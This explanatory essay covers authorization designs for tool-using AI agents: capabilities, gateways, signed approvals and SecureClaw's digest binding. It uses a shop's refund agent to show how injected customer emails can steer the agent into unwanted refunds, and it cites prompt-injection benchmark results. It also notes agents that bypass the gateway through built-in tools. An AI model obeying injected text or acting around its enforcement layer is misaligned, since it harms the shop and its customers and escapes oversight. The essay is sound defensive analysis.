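Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the revision as a decisive hardening that turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into fixed requirements. However, the protocol's June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required clients to name the target. Under the current text, naming the target binds a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports that feature.

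Even with full support, audience restriction limits only where someone can use a token. It doesn't restrict the token to a particular order or identify whose words prompted the call. The request for the unwanted refund on order 4502 would carry tokens that satisfy all these rules.

### The Asana exposure

Asana, a project management software company, released a Model Context Protocol server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown customers' data to users in other organizations. According to UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, the company took the server offline at once, fixed the code and began notifying customers on 16 June. The bug could have exposed projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects, within the limits of each user's permissions. Asana said that no hack was involved and that there was no sign anyone had viewed another organization's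 data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected.

The Asana incident looks like the shared gateway above, in which a single server can reach many organizations' data and returns some of it to the wrong one. But it may have had a different cause. The notice attributes it to a bug in Asana's code without describing the bug. An error in temporary storage, for example, could mix up two customers' results even if the server had checked each request against the right user. The incident is good evidence that servers of this kind can fail to keep customers' data separate, but weaker evidence about confused deputies.

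### Whether a name should carry authority

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. The compiler starts with a capability for STAT, which replaces both the file's name and the license. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a second capability, for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who wanted to overwrite BILL would need a capability for BILL, and has none. Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but he reports that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms.

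Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) generalized this case in *Capability Myths Demolished*. In a system of access control lists, each resource has a list of who may use it, but people refer to the resource by a name that carries no authority. Name and authority therefore reach the program separately, and recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies. If the two cannot be separated, an attacker cannot name a resource without already having the right to use it, so the kind of attack that destroyed BILL "simply cannot occur".

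Miller and colleagues identify a second fault, *ambient authority*: authority that applies to whatever a program does, without the program selecting it. Tymshare's compiler could not specify which of its permissions to use. Giving a program a separate key for each purpose solves this, provided the program uses each key for the right purpose. A program that tries every key until one works can still be led to misuse its authority. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

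In a capability design, the shop's system might respond to the returned parcel's arrival by issuing a capability to refund up to 80 euros for order 4471 to the account that paid. Ana receives the capability with the case, and the agent software attaches it to the call. The customer's email can still mention order 4502, but an order number alone is no longer enough to get a refund.

The rival approach keeps names and gives the check more information about the caller. Surapani and colleagues come close to this approach, arguing that each decision should take account of the whole chain of principals and the origin of the content behind the call. The "switch hats" call and the policy layer in Ana's shop also take this approach, as does the Model Context Protocol's advice on handles such as shopping-basket identifiers. The server should store each basket under both the handle and the user's verified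 identity, so that another user who obtains the handle can't use it to retrieve the basket.

This approach suits existing services, which already work with order numbers and account names. Capabilities would have to be added on top of those services, and Hardy warns that in systems that mixed the two approaches, the combined drawbacks sometimes outweighed the benefits. However, this approach requires every program that handles a request to pass on the caller's details correctly, and every check to use them.

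*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves that confused deputies, by its definition, cannot occur if every effect passes through the check and the system correctly traces each effect to the request that caused it. The second assumption is harder to meet. Restricting who may start a new chain of authority does not guarantee it, because a trusted program can act on somebody's request and still record the action as its own. For example, the shop's nightly refund script might read a list that the agent can edit. If a customer's email gets the agent to add a line, the script sends the payment that night on the shop's authority, and no record connects it to the customer.

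Capabilities have a gap of their own. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, which supports Miller and colleagues. But they also showed that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) describes two kinds of attack from their work, and both have counterparts in the shop:

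- In a *value attack*, the attacker controls a value that the deputy writes somewhere important. The capability for order 4471 allows up to 80 euros. If the customer sent back only half the goods, an email could still persuade the model to enter the full 80.
- In a *control-flow attack*, the attacker influences which privileged action takes place. If Ana holds capabilities for ten refunds and has put one on hold, an email could lead the agent to process that one anyway. Nothing from the email need appear in the call.

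In both cases the agent presents a genuine capability for an order it is allowed to refund, so a check of possession passes.

Rajani and colleagues' defense tracks which principals influenced each value. In the full version, it also tracks who influenced the condition that led the program to its current step. It blocks a write if anyone who influenced the write lacks rights to the target. They proved that the full version prevents confused-deputy attacks, with an allowance for *endorsement*, a deliberate step in which trusted code accepts a value despite its origin. *Type-Confusion Security* also favors information-flow controls, which it describes as less error-prone than capabilities.

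Strict tracking is awkward for a language model because any sentence in the customer's email might have influenced any later tool call. Once the model had read the email, the tracker would have to block the correct refund for order 4471 along with the wrong one. To let the correct refund through, either Ana would have to endorse it with a click or the policy layer would need a rule that endorses it.

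Neither camp has a complete remedy for agents that misuse their authority. Capabilities deal with Hardy's original problem, in which an outsider names a target they have no right to, but they do much less when someone talks an agent into misusing authority it properly holds. More information about the caller helps with that only if the caller and the attacker are different people, and in Ana's case the policy layer cannot distinguish the two.

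### Signed messages and their limit

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, builds and tests a design of the second type, with the caller's identity at its centre. Applied to the refund, it would work like this:

1. Ana's software signs her message with a secret key that she shares with the gateway. The signature covers her identity, the session, a hash of her words, the time and a random number for one use only.
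2. The gateway, on a separate machine, verifies the signature. It also checks that the message is no more than 300 seconds old and that nobody has used the random number before. It then records Ana as the active user.
3. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up the user behind that message and applies the rules for her role, the call's arguments and the rate of calls.

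The agent has no credentials for the gateway's machine, so it cannot read or change the rules. An email claiming that the manager has approved a refund does not affect the rules, because the manager did not sign it.

Kodathala drew the test cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, files and shell access. Kodathala counted nine of the study's 11 cases as within the gateway's scope. Seven were failures of identity or authorization, and two involved exhausted resources. The full design blocked all nine. A version modelled on Uchibeke's design, which checked arguments but not the user's identity, blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner also needs, such as the shell. A rule that doesn't check the user's identity has to allow such a tool for everyone or for no one.

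A third version, which had delegation tokens but no rules about arguments, blocked none of the nine. Kodathala does not consider this a flaw in such tokens, because their designers intend them to work alongside a policy engine.

These numbers come from an ablation, a test that removes parts of a design to find out what each contributes. Kodathala reimplemented the rival designs' policy logic instead of running their code, and also decided which cases were in scope, so the nine-against-four result does not measure how Uchibeke's product performs. It does show that the problem of telling Ana from Ben also arises in cases drawn from real agents.

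The paper also tests 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, run five times each. Models that completed all eight never attempted the dangerous call in 38% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. The gateway stopped every attempt, though Kodathala points out that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block it. More informatively, a content-safety classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks. The attacks were unauthorized actions worded as ordinary requests, so their text contained little for a filter to detect.

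None of this helps if the agent can act without going through the gateway. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model carried out the sensitive action through the program's built-in tools and never called the gateway. Operators have to switch off those tools or keep the credentials where only the gateway can access them.

According to the paper, signed identity is decisive only when the attacker is someone other than the active user. When an injected instruction runs under the active user's authority, only that user's rules restrict what it can do.

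Kodathala's other benchmark, the banking tasks from the standard prompt-injection test AgentDojo, illustrates this. The hostile text takes effect during the legitimate user's own session, so the signature added nothing. A list of known payees blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, and any policy layer with the same list would have done the same. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. The test was small, with 20 attack pairs per condition, and neither model let an attack succeed even without a defence, so the list blocked legitimate work without lowering the attack success rate.

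Ana's signature covers the words "refund order 4471 in full", but not the tool calls the model writes after reading them. While her message is active, a call to refund order 4502 can carry the same identifier as the call she wanted, and the gateway will check both against her limits.

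## Tying a remote decision to the action that is carried out

When the policy layer approves Ana's 80-euro refund for order 4471, the enforcer still has to receive the decision and match it to the right call. Agent systems do this in three main ways. A gateway can intercept every call and decide whether to allow it, the local software can query a remote service and apply its decision, or the call can carry a signed token. The methods differ mostly in what the enforcer has to accept without verifying.

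### A gateway in the path of every call

AWS's AgentCore uses a gateway. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes it, the gateway intercepts each request that passes through it, and a policy engine evaluates the request before the tool runs. If the refund tool takes whole euros, the shop's rule in the Cedar language might be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
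  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") && principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The role comes from Ana's signed login token, and `context.input` holds the arguments the model generated. Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` rule matches it, so Ben gets no refund. A matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`, as AWS explains, so the shop could block refunds to a suspicious account without changing Ana's rule.

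This rule still allows the 150-euro refund for order 4471. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context a policy can read is the tool's input, which doesn't include the 80 euros the customer paid. (This isn't quite consistent with AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, which also mentions conditions on the time of day.) The shop could supply the price with a *request interceptor*, custom code that can replace the body of a request before the gateway calls the tool. The interceptor would look up the order and write the price into a field that the tool declares, overwriting anything the model put there. Cedar could then compare the price with the refund amount.

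AgentCore also supports rules about what has already happened in a session, such as a cap on the number or total amount of refunds. These rules would not stop the agent from repeating Monday's refund in a new session on Tuesday.

If an interceptor's custom code rewrote a request after the policy check, the tool would receive a request that the policy engine had never evaluated. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, gives the safe order, in which the interceptor runs first, Cedar evaluates the transformed request, and the gateway sends that same request to the tool.

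In this design the shop doesn't have to protect an approval on its way to the enforcer, because AWS runs both the policy engine and the gateway that enforces its decisions. The gateway still has to query the policy engine, and AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that a gateway without permission to do so will deny every tool call. The payment service receives only a valid credential. It has to trust that the gateway checked the call, that nobody else holds the credential, and that the shop has turned enforcement on. The shop could have left AgentCore in its log-only mode, which tests rules without blocking anything.

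### A query and its answer

An organization that runs its own enforcement point can have it query a remote decision point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes that exchange. The enforcement point sends the requester's identity, the action, the object and the circumstances, and the decision point returns an answer. Neither depends on how the other works internally, so the organization could replace the decision point and keep its enforcement point. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* describes the answer as an allow or deny, with optional additions such as a requirement for a stronger login.

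For Ana's refund, the policy layer's entire response could be `{"decision": true}`, with no order number, amount or account. The enforcer therefore has to rely on the connection as its only evidence that the response came from the policy layer. It also has to match the response to the right request. That is easy if the enforcer requests the decision itself, because it can hold the call, send the policy layer a copy, and run the held call once it is approved. It is much harder if the agent software requests the decision and then passes both the call and the response to the enforcer.

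Long waits raise the same problem. If a refund needs the manager's approval, hours may pass between the request and the payment. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the standard, offers a mode in which the policy layer evaluates the request again at enforcement, so the manager's approval alone doesn't release the payment.

### A token that travels with the call

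A token lets the enforcer check a decision without contacting the policy layer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential design based on web cookies. Cookies are simple and widely used, but they are easy to steal and give whoever holds them broad authority. A macaroon is a cookie with *caveats*, conditions that narrow what it permits.

Birgisson and colleagues protect the caveats with a chain of HMACs. HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody without it can produce the right code for a new message. For Ana's refund, the chain could be:

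```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "refunds by Ana")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 4471")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 80")
```

The token contains the three pieces of text and s2. The enforcer has the root key, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with s2 and test the caveats against the call. Ana's software can add another caveat, such as the account number, by computing one more HMAC from s2. It can't remove the 80-euro limit, because that would require s1, which nobody can work out from s2. The enforcer has to trust that the root key is still secret. The policy layer has to trust the enforcer, because the enforcer can use the root key to make macaroons as well as verify them.

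Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, avoid that last problem with public-key signatures, which the gateway can verify but not create. Their policy engine judges each proposed call and, if it approves, signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a call limit. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The gateway checks the signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource match those it names.

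AgentCap examines a call's exact arguments when it decides whether to issue the token, but the token does not contain them. The policy's author marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and the engine refuses any value for them that appears only in untrusted content. An account number found only in a customer's email would be refused, but it would pass if Ana's own instruction included it. The issued token authorizes one transfer in the next 30 seconds, and nothing in the gateway's list of checks ties it to a particular account. Suresh and Gao assume that the wrapper that requests the token and the connection that carries the call can be trusted. In Ana's shop the agent software is untrusted, so the wrapper would have to run somewhere else.

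Under these assumptions, AgentCap reduced the success rate of 949 attacks in the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments that the policy had not marked as sensitive or values from fields that it had not labelled. Others aimed only to make the model write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

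Queries and tokens can also be combined. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, September 2026 draft) describes a server that queries a policy decision point before issuing a token. The answer can affect what the token contains.

### The gap in a bare "allow"

Suppose the shop's agent software sends the policy layer a request to refund 80 euros to the account that paid, and the policy layer correctly returns "allow". The software then sends the enforcer that decision with a call that names a different account. The new account number has the right form, so the schema accepts it, and the enforcer sends the money to the wrong account because it has an "allow". The policy layer and the form check both worked as designed. The change to the call could have come from an attacker or from a bug in code that retries failed requests. Programmers call this kind of flaw a *time-of-check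 to time-of-use* gap.

To close it, the enforcer needs a third check, which establishes that the approval is genuine, fresh, unused and about this request. In the notation used earlier for form checks and authorization, it looks like this:

```
match(request, approval, keys, clock, used approvals) → accept or reject
```

This differs from a form check because two identical calls can get different results if only one comes with a valid approval. It also differs from authorization, since the enforcer can run it without knowing who Ana is, what her limit is or what order 4471 cost.

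Each of the four tests prevents a different failure. If the enforcer doesn't test whether the approval is genuine, the agent software can write its own. If it doesn't check the approval's age, an approval from last month still works after the manager has lowered Ana's limit. If it doesn't record which approvals it has used, one approval can be used to pay 80 euros several times. If it doesn't compare the approval with the request, Ben's permission to look up a parcel can be used to release a refund.

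The check makes the enforcer more complex because it needs secret keys, a reasonably accurate clock and a record of used approvals that survives a restart, whereas a form check needs only a schema. None of these involves the shop's business rules, so the enforcer should still be small enough to inspect.

When the enforcer requests the decision itself and runs exactly the call it submitted, an authenticated connection can provide most of the link between the decision and the action. AgentCore's gateway is in roughly that position. A separate approval with its own protection becomes necessary when untrusted software carries the approval, or when the call passes through intermediaries between the decision and the payment.

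*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company behind the product of that name, describes an executor that runs an action only with an approval tied to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the request. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without an approval succeeded, and a request submitted a million times by 64 parallel workers never ran twice. The paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defining coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 got through, which is hard to reconcile with the direct-call result. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program.

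Faramesh detects repeated requests by their hash, which could block legitimate work. If a customer returns two 40-euro items from the same order on different days, the second refund would count as a repeat unless some field distinguishes it from the first. Giving each approval its own identifier avoids this.

### SecureClaw's PREVIEW–COMMIT protocol

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) builds all four tests into a two-phase protocol. In the PREVIEW phase, the system obtains a decision about a complete request. In the COMMIT phase, it carries out exactly that request or does nothing. The protocol treats the model and the agent software as hostile and three other components as trusted: a gateway that assembles requests, a policy engine, and an *executor*, which serves as the enforcer and is the only component that can reach the payment service.

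Ana's refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent software proposes `issue_refund` with an order, an amount and an account. The gateway adds Ana's verified identity, the session and any other facts that affect the payment or its approval, such as the version of the rules in force.
2. The gateway writes the request in *canonical form*, the single agreed encoding in which equal requests have equal bytes. It then computes a digest with a secret key k that it shares with the executor:

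   h = HMAC(k, Canon(request))

3. The gateway submits the full request to the policy engine. The resulting approval contains h, the decision, a time stamp and an identifier for this particular action. A code made with a different secret key protects the approval against changes.
4. The executor receives the request and the approval, and computes h again from the request it has received. It verifies the code on the approval, compares the two digests, and checks that the decision is "allow" and the time stamp is recent. It also checks that the action identifier is unused and marks it as used, all in one indivisible step.
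5. If every check passes, the executor calls the payment service. Otherwise it refuses.

Some actions also require a person's confirmation. That confirmation is tied to the same digest, so confirming the 80-euro refund can't authorize a different payment.

PREVIEW–COMMIT is stricter than an argument filter, which has nothing to inspect when a tool takes no arguments, such as one that cancels all of today's deliveries. The protocol still requires an approval specific to that call, caller and session.

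### The refund with a changed account

Say the customer paid from account A17, and the policy engine approves a refund to it. The agent software then replaces A17 with B93 and presents the old approval. In a simplified canonical form, the two requests are:

```
approved:  {"account":"A17","amount":80,"caller":"ana","order":4471,"session":"S5","tool":"issue_refund"}
presented: {"account":"B93","amount":80,"caller":"ana","order":4471,"session":"S5","tool":"issue_refund"}
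```

Only three characters differ, but HMAC is built so that any change to the message gives an unrelated digest. SecureClaw's version produces a 256-bit digest, so the chance that these two strings share one is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. The approval contains the digest of the first string and the executor computes the digest of the second, so the two don't match and the executor refuses to carry out the action.

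The agent software cannot send the money to account B93 by other means either. If it edits the digest inside the approval, the approval's own code no longer verifies, and the software lacks the key to make a new one. If it requests a new approval for B93, the policy engine checks the order and refuses. It can present the original request with the original approval, but that pays the customer 80 euros, as intended, and works only once.

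If Ana notices a typing mistake in the refund amount after the approval, the corrected refund needs a new approval, because the executor cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attack.

The digest also protects only what the request contains. If the tool accepted "default account" in place of an account number, somebody could change the customer's default account after the approval. The money would then go to a different account, even though the request and its digest had not changed. Ma and Schmid address this by including a version number for any stored record that can change. In the shop, putting the account number itself in the call is simpler.

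### What the theorem promises

Ma and Schmid prove a result about this protocol, their Theorem 1. It imagines an attacker who controls the agent software completely and can request approvals and submit calls as often as they like. The attacker wins if the executor accepts a request that the policy engine never allowed, accepts a request that differs from the approved one, or accepts the same approval twice. According to the theorem, if eight premises hold, then

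Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Pr[forging an approval] + Pr[two different requests share a digest]

Both terms on the right-hand side are tiny. If HMAC behaves as cryptographers expect, the second term stays below one in 10<sup>50</sup> even after a trillion requests. The practical risk is that one of the premises is false.

| Premise | Kind | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody without the key can forge an approval | Cryptographic | The agent software can't write its own "allow" |
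| Different requests practically never share a digest | Cryptographic | A changed account changes h |
| The gateway and the executor encode requests identically, and equal encodings have equal effects | Deployment | Both programs must take "80" to mean 80 euros |
| The request includes every field that can change the effect | Deployment | The call names an account number, or the version of the record that holds it |
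| Any required confirmation belongs to this exact approval | Deployment | Ana's click on one refund can't confirm another |
| The executor enforces the time limit | Deployment | The clocks must roughly agree |
| The executor tests for reuse and records the use in one step, and the record survives a crash | Deployment | A restart must not lead to a second payment |
| Every route to the effect goes through the executor | Deployment | A nightly script that pays refunds directly breaks this premise |

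Ma and Schmid class the last four as deployment premises. The two about encoding belong with them because they depend on how well programmers write and maintain the code, rather than on the strength of the HMAC. The premise of identical encoding is especially easy to break when different teams write the gateway and the executor.

The formula includes no probability that the deployment premises fail, because the theorem assumes they hold. For example, the attacker wins by getting the executor to accept an approval twice, but the theorem rules this out by assuming that the executor's record of used approvals never fails. It also assumes that the gateway, the policy engine and the executor are honest. The theorem is most useful as a checklist of the six deployment premises. If an operator can vouch for them, the risk from the cryptography is small.

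### Benchmark results

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 629 AgentDojo attacks and 2,000 attacks from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB). They compared it with an undefended agent, with Faramesh, and with IPIGuard and DRIFT, two defences that work inside the agent software.

| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | ASB: successful attacks | ASB: tasks completed under attack |
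|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.48% | 70.1% | 91.65% | 0.85% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 64.95% | 99.60% | 22.05% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 59.79% | 87.75% | 0.45% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 60.8% | 0% | 3.70% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 60.8% | 0% | 88.90% |

SecureClaw stopped all 2,000 ASB attacks and all but four of the AgentDojo attacks. The age of the model doesn't seem to explain the ASB result. Ma and Schmid repeated that test with four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, and again saw no successful attack. Without a defence, 64.6% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus.

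But these percentages are weak evidence for the digest. In both benchmarks, hostile text steers the model before it proposes a call. The policy engine then evaluates that same bad call, and nobody alters a request after its approval, so the digests would always match. Faramesh also ties approvals to exact requests, yet 22.89% of the AgentDojo attacks got past it. The difference probably comes from the rules each system applied, and Ma and Schmid supplied Faramesh's policies for the test.

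The direct evidence comes from a smaller set of tests in which the agent software is hostile. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 adversarial requests with forged codes, changed recipients, mismatched sessions, expired time stamps and reused approvals. The executor denied all 25 and accepted all four legitimate requests. In a separate payment test, it blocked a change from $100 to $10,000, a redirected payment, a forged approval and a replay. With the executor's checks switched off, all four attacks succeeded. The tests show that the code does what the protocol requires in the cases its designers thought of. They can't establish a failure rate, because the 25 requests were not a random sample of the attacks a real system would face. Four legitimate requests are also too few to show how often the executor would wrongly refuse one.

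SecureClaw completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (59 tasks), while the undefended agent completed 70.1%. A later run of the same system completed 55, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Binding is probably not the main cause. SecureClaw also hides sensitive data from the model, which sees only a reference such as `INV_42` and a short summary that may leave out something it needs. In the later runs, trusted code translated some references back into real values for the tools and the benchmark's scoring. Without that translation, the agent completed only 45 tasks.

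Hiding the data from the model helps prevent leaks that binding can't, because refusing a payment doesn't undo a leak of something the model has already read. On the AgentLeak benchmark, private data leaked in 93.95% of 496 attacks on the undefended agent. The rate was the same with Faramesh, which lets the model read the data, but only 3.23% with SecureClaw.

When SecureClaw's executor refuses an action, it returns a fixed message with a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval, so the agent can continue the task. In a sample of 50 ASB tasks, these messages raised completion from 70% to 86% without letting any attack through.

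A policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average. All the components ran on one computer, so the figure leaves out the network delay between a shop and a remote policy layer. It also covers mainly the decision, not the executor's verification. The cryptography is unlikely to add much, because AgentCap's gateway verifies a token in a median of about 80 microseconds.

### The four attacks that policy allowed

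In all four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw, the executor ran exactly the request the policy engine had approved. In three, the agent directed a permitted kind of action at a target the attacker had chosen. In the fourth, it made a permitted change to the wrong object in a workspace. Theorem 1 explicitly excludes such cases, because it doesn't guarantee that an approved request is what the user wanted.

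The unwanted refund for order 4502 would also get through, because it breaks none of the shop's rules. The approval is genuine, unexpired, unused and tied to this request, so the executor pays 60 euros for goods the customer kept. A longer digest or a shorter time limit would not stop the payment.

As a remedy, Ma and Schmid propose finer rules about who an action may target, which objects it may affect and at what stage of a task it may occur. A rule requiring a record of the returned goods would be one example, provided the agent cannot write to that record.

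## What is lost when either side is compromised

The 60-euro refund for order 4502 goes wrong even though the gateway, the policy layer and the enforcer are all uncompromised. An attacker who takes over one of these components does not need to mislead the model, and the possible damage depends heavily on which component is compromised.

### One component at a time

For each part of SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid list the guarantees the system loses when an attacker controls that part. The table below applies their list to Ana's shop and adds a case they do not include, in which the attacker has only a copy of the key that protects approvals.

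| What the attacker holds | What the attacker can do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Request any refund that the rules allow Ana to make, including the one for order 4502 | The policy layer refuses everything else, and the enforcer refuses a request that differs from the approved one |
| Gateway that assembles requests | Put Ana's name on Ben's request, and read the customer data that passes through | The policy layer still applies its rules, but to a false description |
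| Store of protected values | Read customers' account details and, if nothing else protects the records, swap the account behind a reference | Every refund still needs an approval |
| Policy layer | Approve any well-formed refund to any account | The schema's fixed range, and the enforcer's refusal to use an approval twice |
| Copy of the approval key | The same, from any machine | The same, and the policy layer's log has no decision to match the payment |
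| Enforcer | Pay out with no approval at all | Only the limits of the payment credential and the payment service |

SecureClaw was designed to handle hostile agent software, so the shop loses least when an attacker controls that side. The attacker can still tell Ana that a refund went through when it didn't, and can read whatever the model reads.

Millstone and colleagues measured how well such a boundary contains an untrusted agent. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the boundary cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Four answers still contained an exact protected value that the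 agent had inferred without receiving it, and in another trial the agent learned something from the number of rows the boundary let through. The trials used manipulated prompts and data, not tampered agent software, but the boundary treats a bad call the same way whatever produced it.

A gateway breach is easy to underestimate because every later check passes. If the gateway puts Ana's name on Ben's request, it computes the digest over the false version. The policy layer then approves that version, and the enforcer finds no mismatch.

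### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could forge tokens that the mail service accepted.

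That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, because Microsoft signs tokens for organizations with different keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the separation failed. In 2018 the company began publishing both kinds of key through one common service. It also gave programmers a library that checked whether a token's signature was mathematically valid, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers assumed the library checked both, so they didn't add the missing check. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

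An enforcer that checks only whether an approval is genuine can let a stolen key approve actions it was never meant to cover. Suppose a shop uses one key to approve parcel look-ups and another to approve refunds. If the enforcer accepts an approval that verifies under any key on its list, a thief with the parcel key can approve refunds. The enforcer must also check that the key may approve that kind of action. A short local table of which tools each key may approve is enough, and the policy layer should not be able to edit it.

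The key was also overdue for retirement. Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but the company still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alerts to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft first said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and that the group reached it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft had by then pursued 46 hypotheses without finding the answer. An operator may therefore have to recover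 from a theft without knowing its cause, so it is important to be able to replace keys quickly everywhere.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert its staff had written using a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. The shop's equivalent is to compare the enforcer's list of payments with the policy layer's list of decisions. A forged approval would appear as a payment with no matching decision. An attacker inside the policy layer could add the missing entry, so a third system should keep copies of both lists.

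The choice of cryptography determines how many places can leak the approval key. Anyone who can verify a SecureClaw approval can also create one, as with macaroons. If forty enforcers share one secret key, an attacker only has to break into the weakest of them to forge approvals for all forty. Giving each enforcer its own key limits the damage to that enforcer. Public-key signatures like AgentCap's avoid the problem because enforcers can verify approvals without holding the key that creates them.

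### Approvals that the enforcer cannot question

An attacker who controls the policy layer can get a genuine approval without stealing a key. For example, the attacker could request a refund of 1,000 euros for order 4471 to account B93 and have the policy layer approve it. The amount is a number within the schema's range, and the account has the right form. The approval is genuine, fresh, unused and matches the request exactly. The refund should be refused because the customer paid 80 euros from a different account and Ana's limit is 200, but the enforcer doesn't have this information, so it has no grounds for refusing.

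Central control also spreads the breach. An attacker who can change the shop's rules, or simply ignore them, reaches all forty tools at once.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how valid approvals can authorize something the approvers did not intend. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from a smart contract that needed signatures from at least three authorized people. The signers used a web interface from another company, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that they believed they were approving a routine internal transfer. The request they signed gave the thieves control of the contract. After checking that the signatures were correct, the contract carried out the request.

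The thieves had altered the interface through a Safe developer's compromised machine. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts, and Bybit said that its investigators had found no compromise of its infrastructure. Both statements can be true, because the signatures covered exactly what the contract executed. The binding held, and the failure happened earlier, in how the request was presented to the people who approved it.

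Rivas and colleagues note that the signing devices may have displayed the real request, but in a form that people could hardly read, and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking operation a month before. A careful signer might have noticed the difference. Rivas and colleagues still advise designers to assume that people will sign without checking.

If the shop requires a manager to confirm large refunds, tying the manager's click to a digest is not enough, because the manager can't tell from a digest what the refund is. The amount and account on the manager's screen must come from the same request that the enforcer will run. The program that draws the screen should also be outside the agent software, which could otherwise show one refund and submit another.

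### A wrong rule and a captured policy layer

A policy layer can also approve a bad refund because somebody wrote the wrong rule. The shop loses the same amount of money as it would if the layer were compromised, but it needs to respond differently.

A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer to every request it covers. If the shop forgot to compare refunds with the price paid, anyone can find the error by reading the rules or by running old orders through them. The log is accurate, so the shop can identify the affected refunds and correct the rule. An attacker who captures the policy layer can make it wrongly approve their own requests while answering everyone else's correctly. The altered interface in the Bybit theft behaved normally except when Bybit's signers handled a transaction from the targeted wallet. Reading the rules won't reveal such an attack, because the program no longer follows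 them, and the log may be false. The shop then has to rebuild the system, replace its keys and check past refunds against other records.

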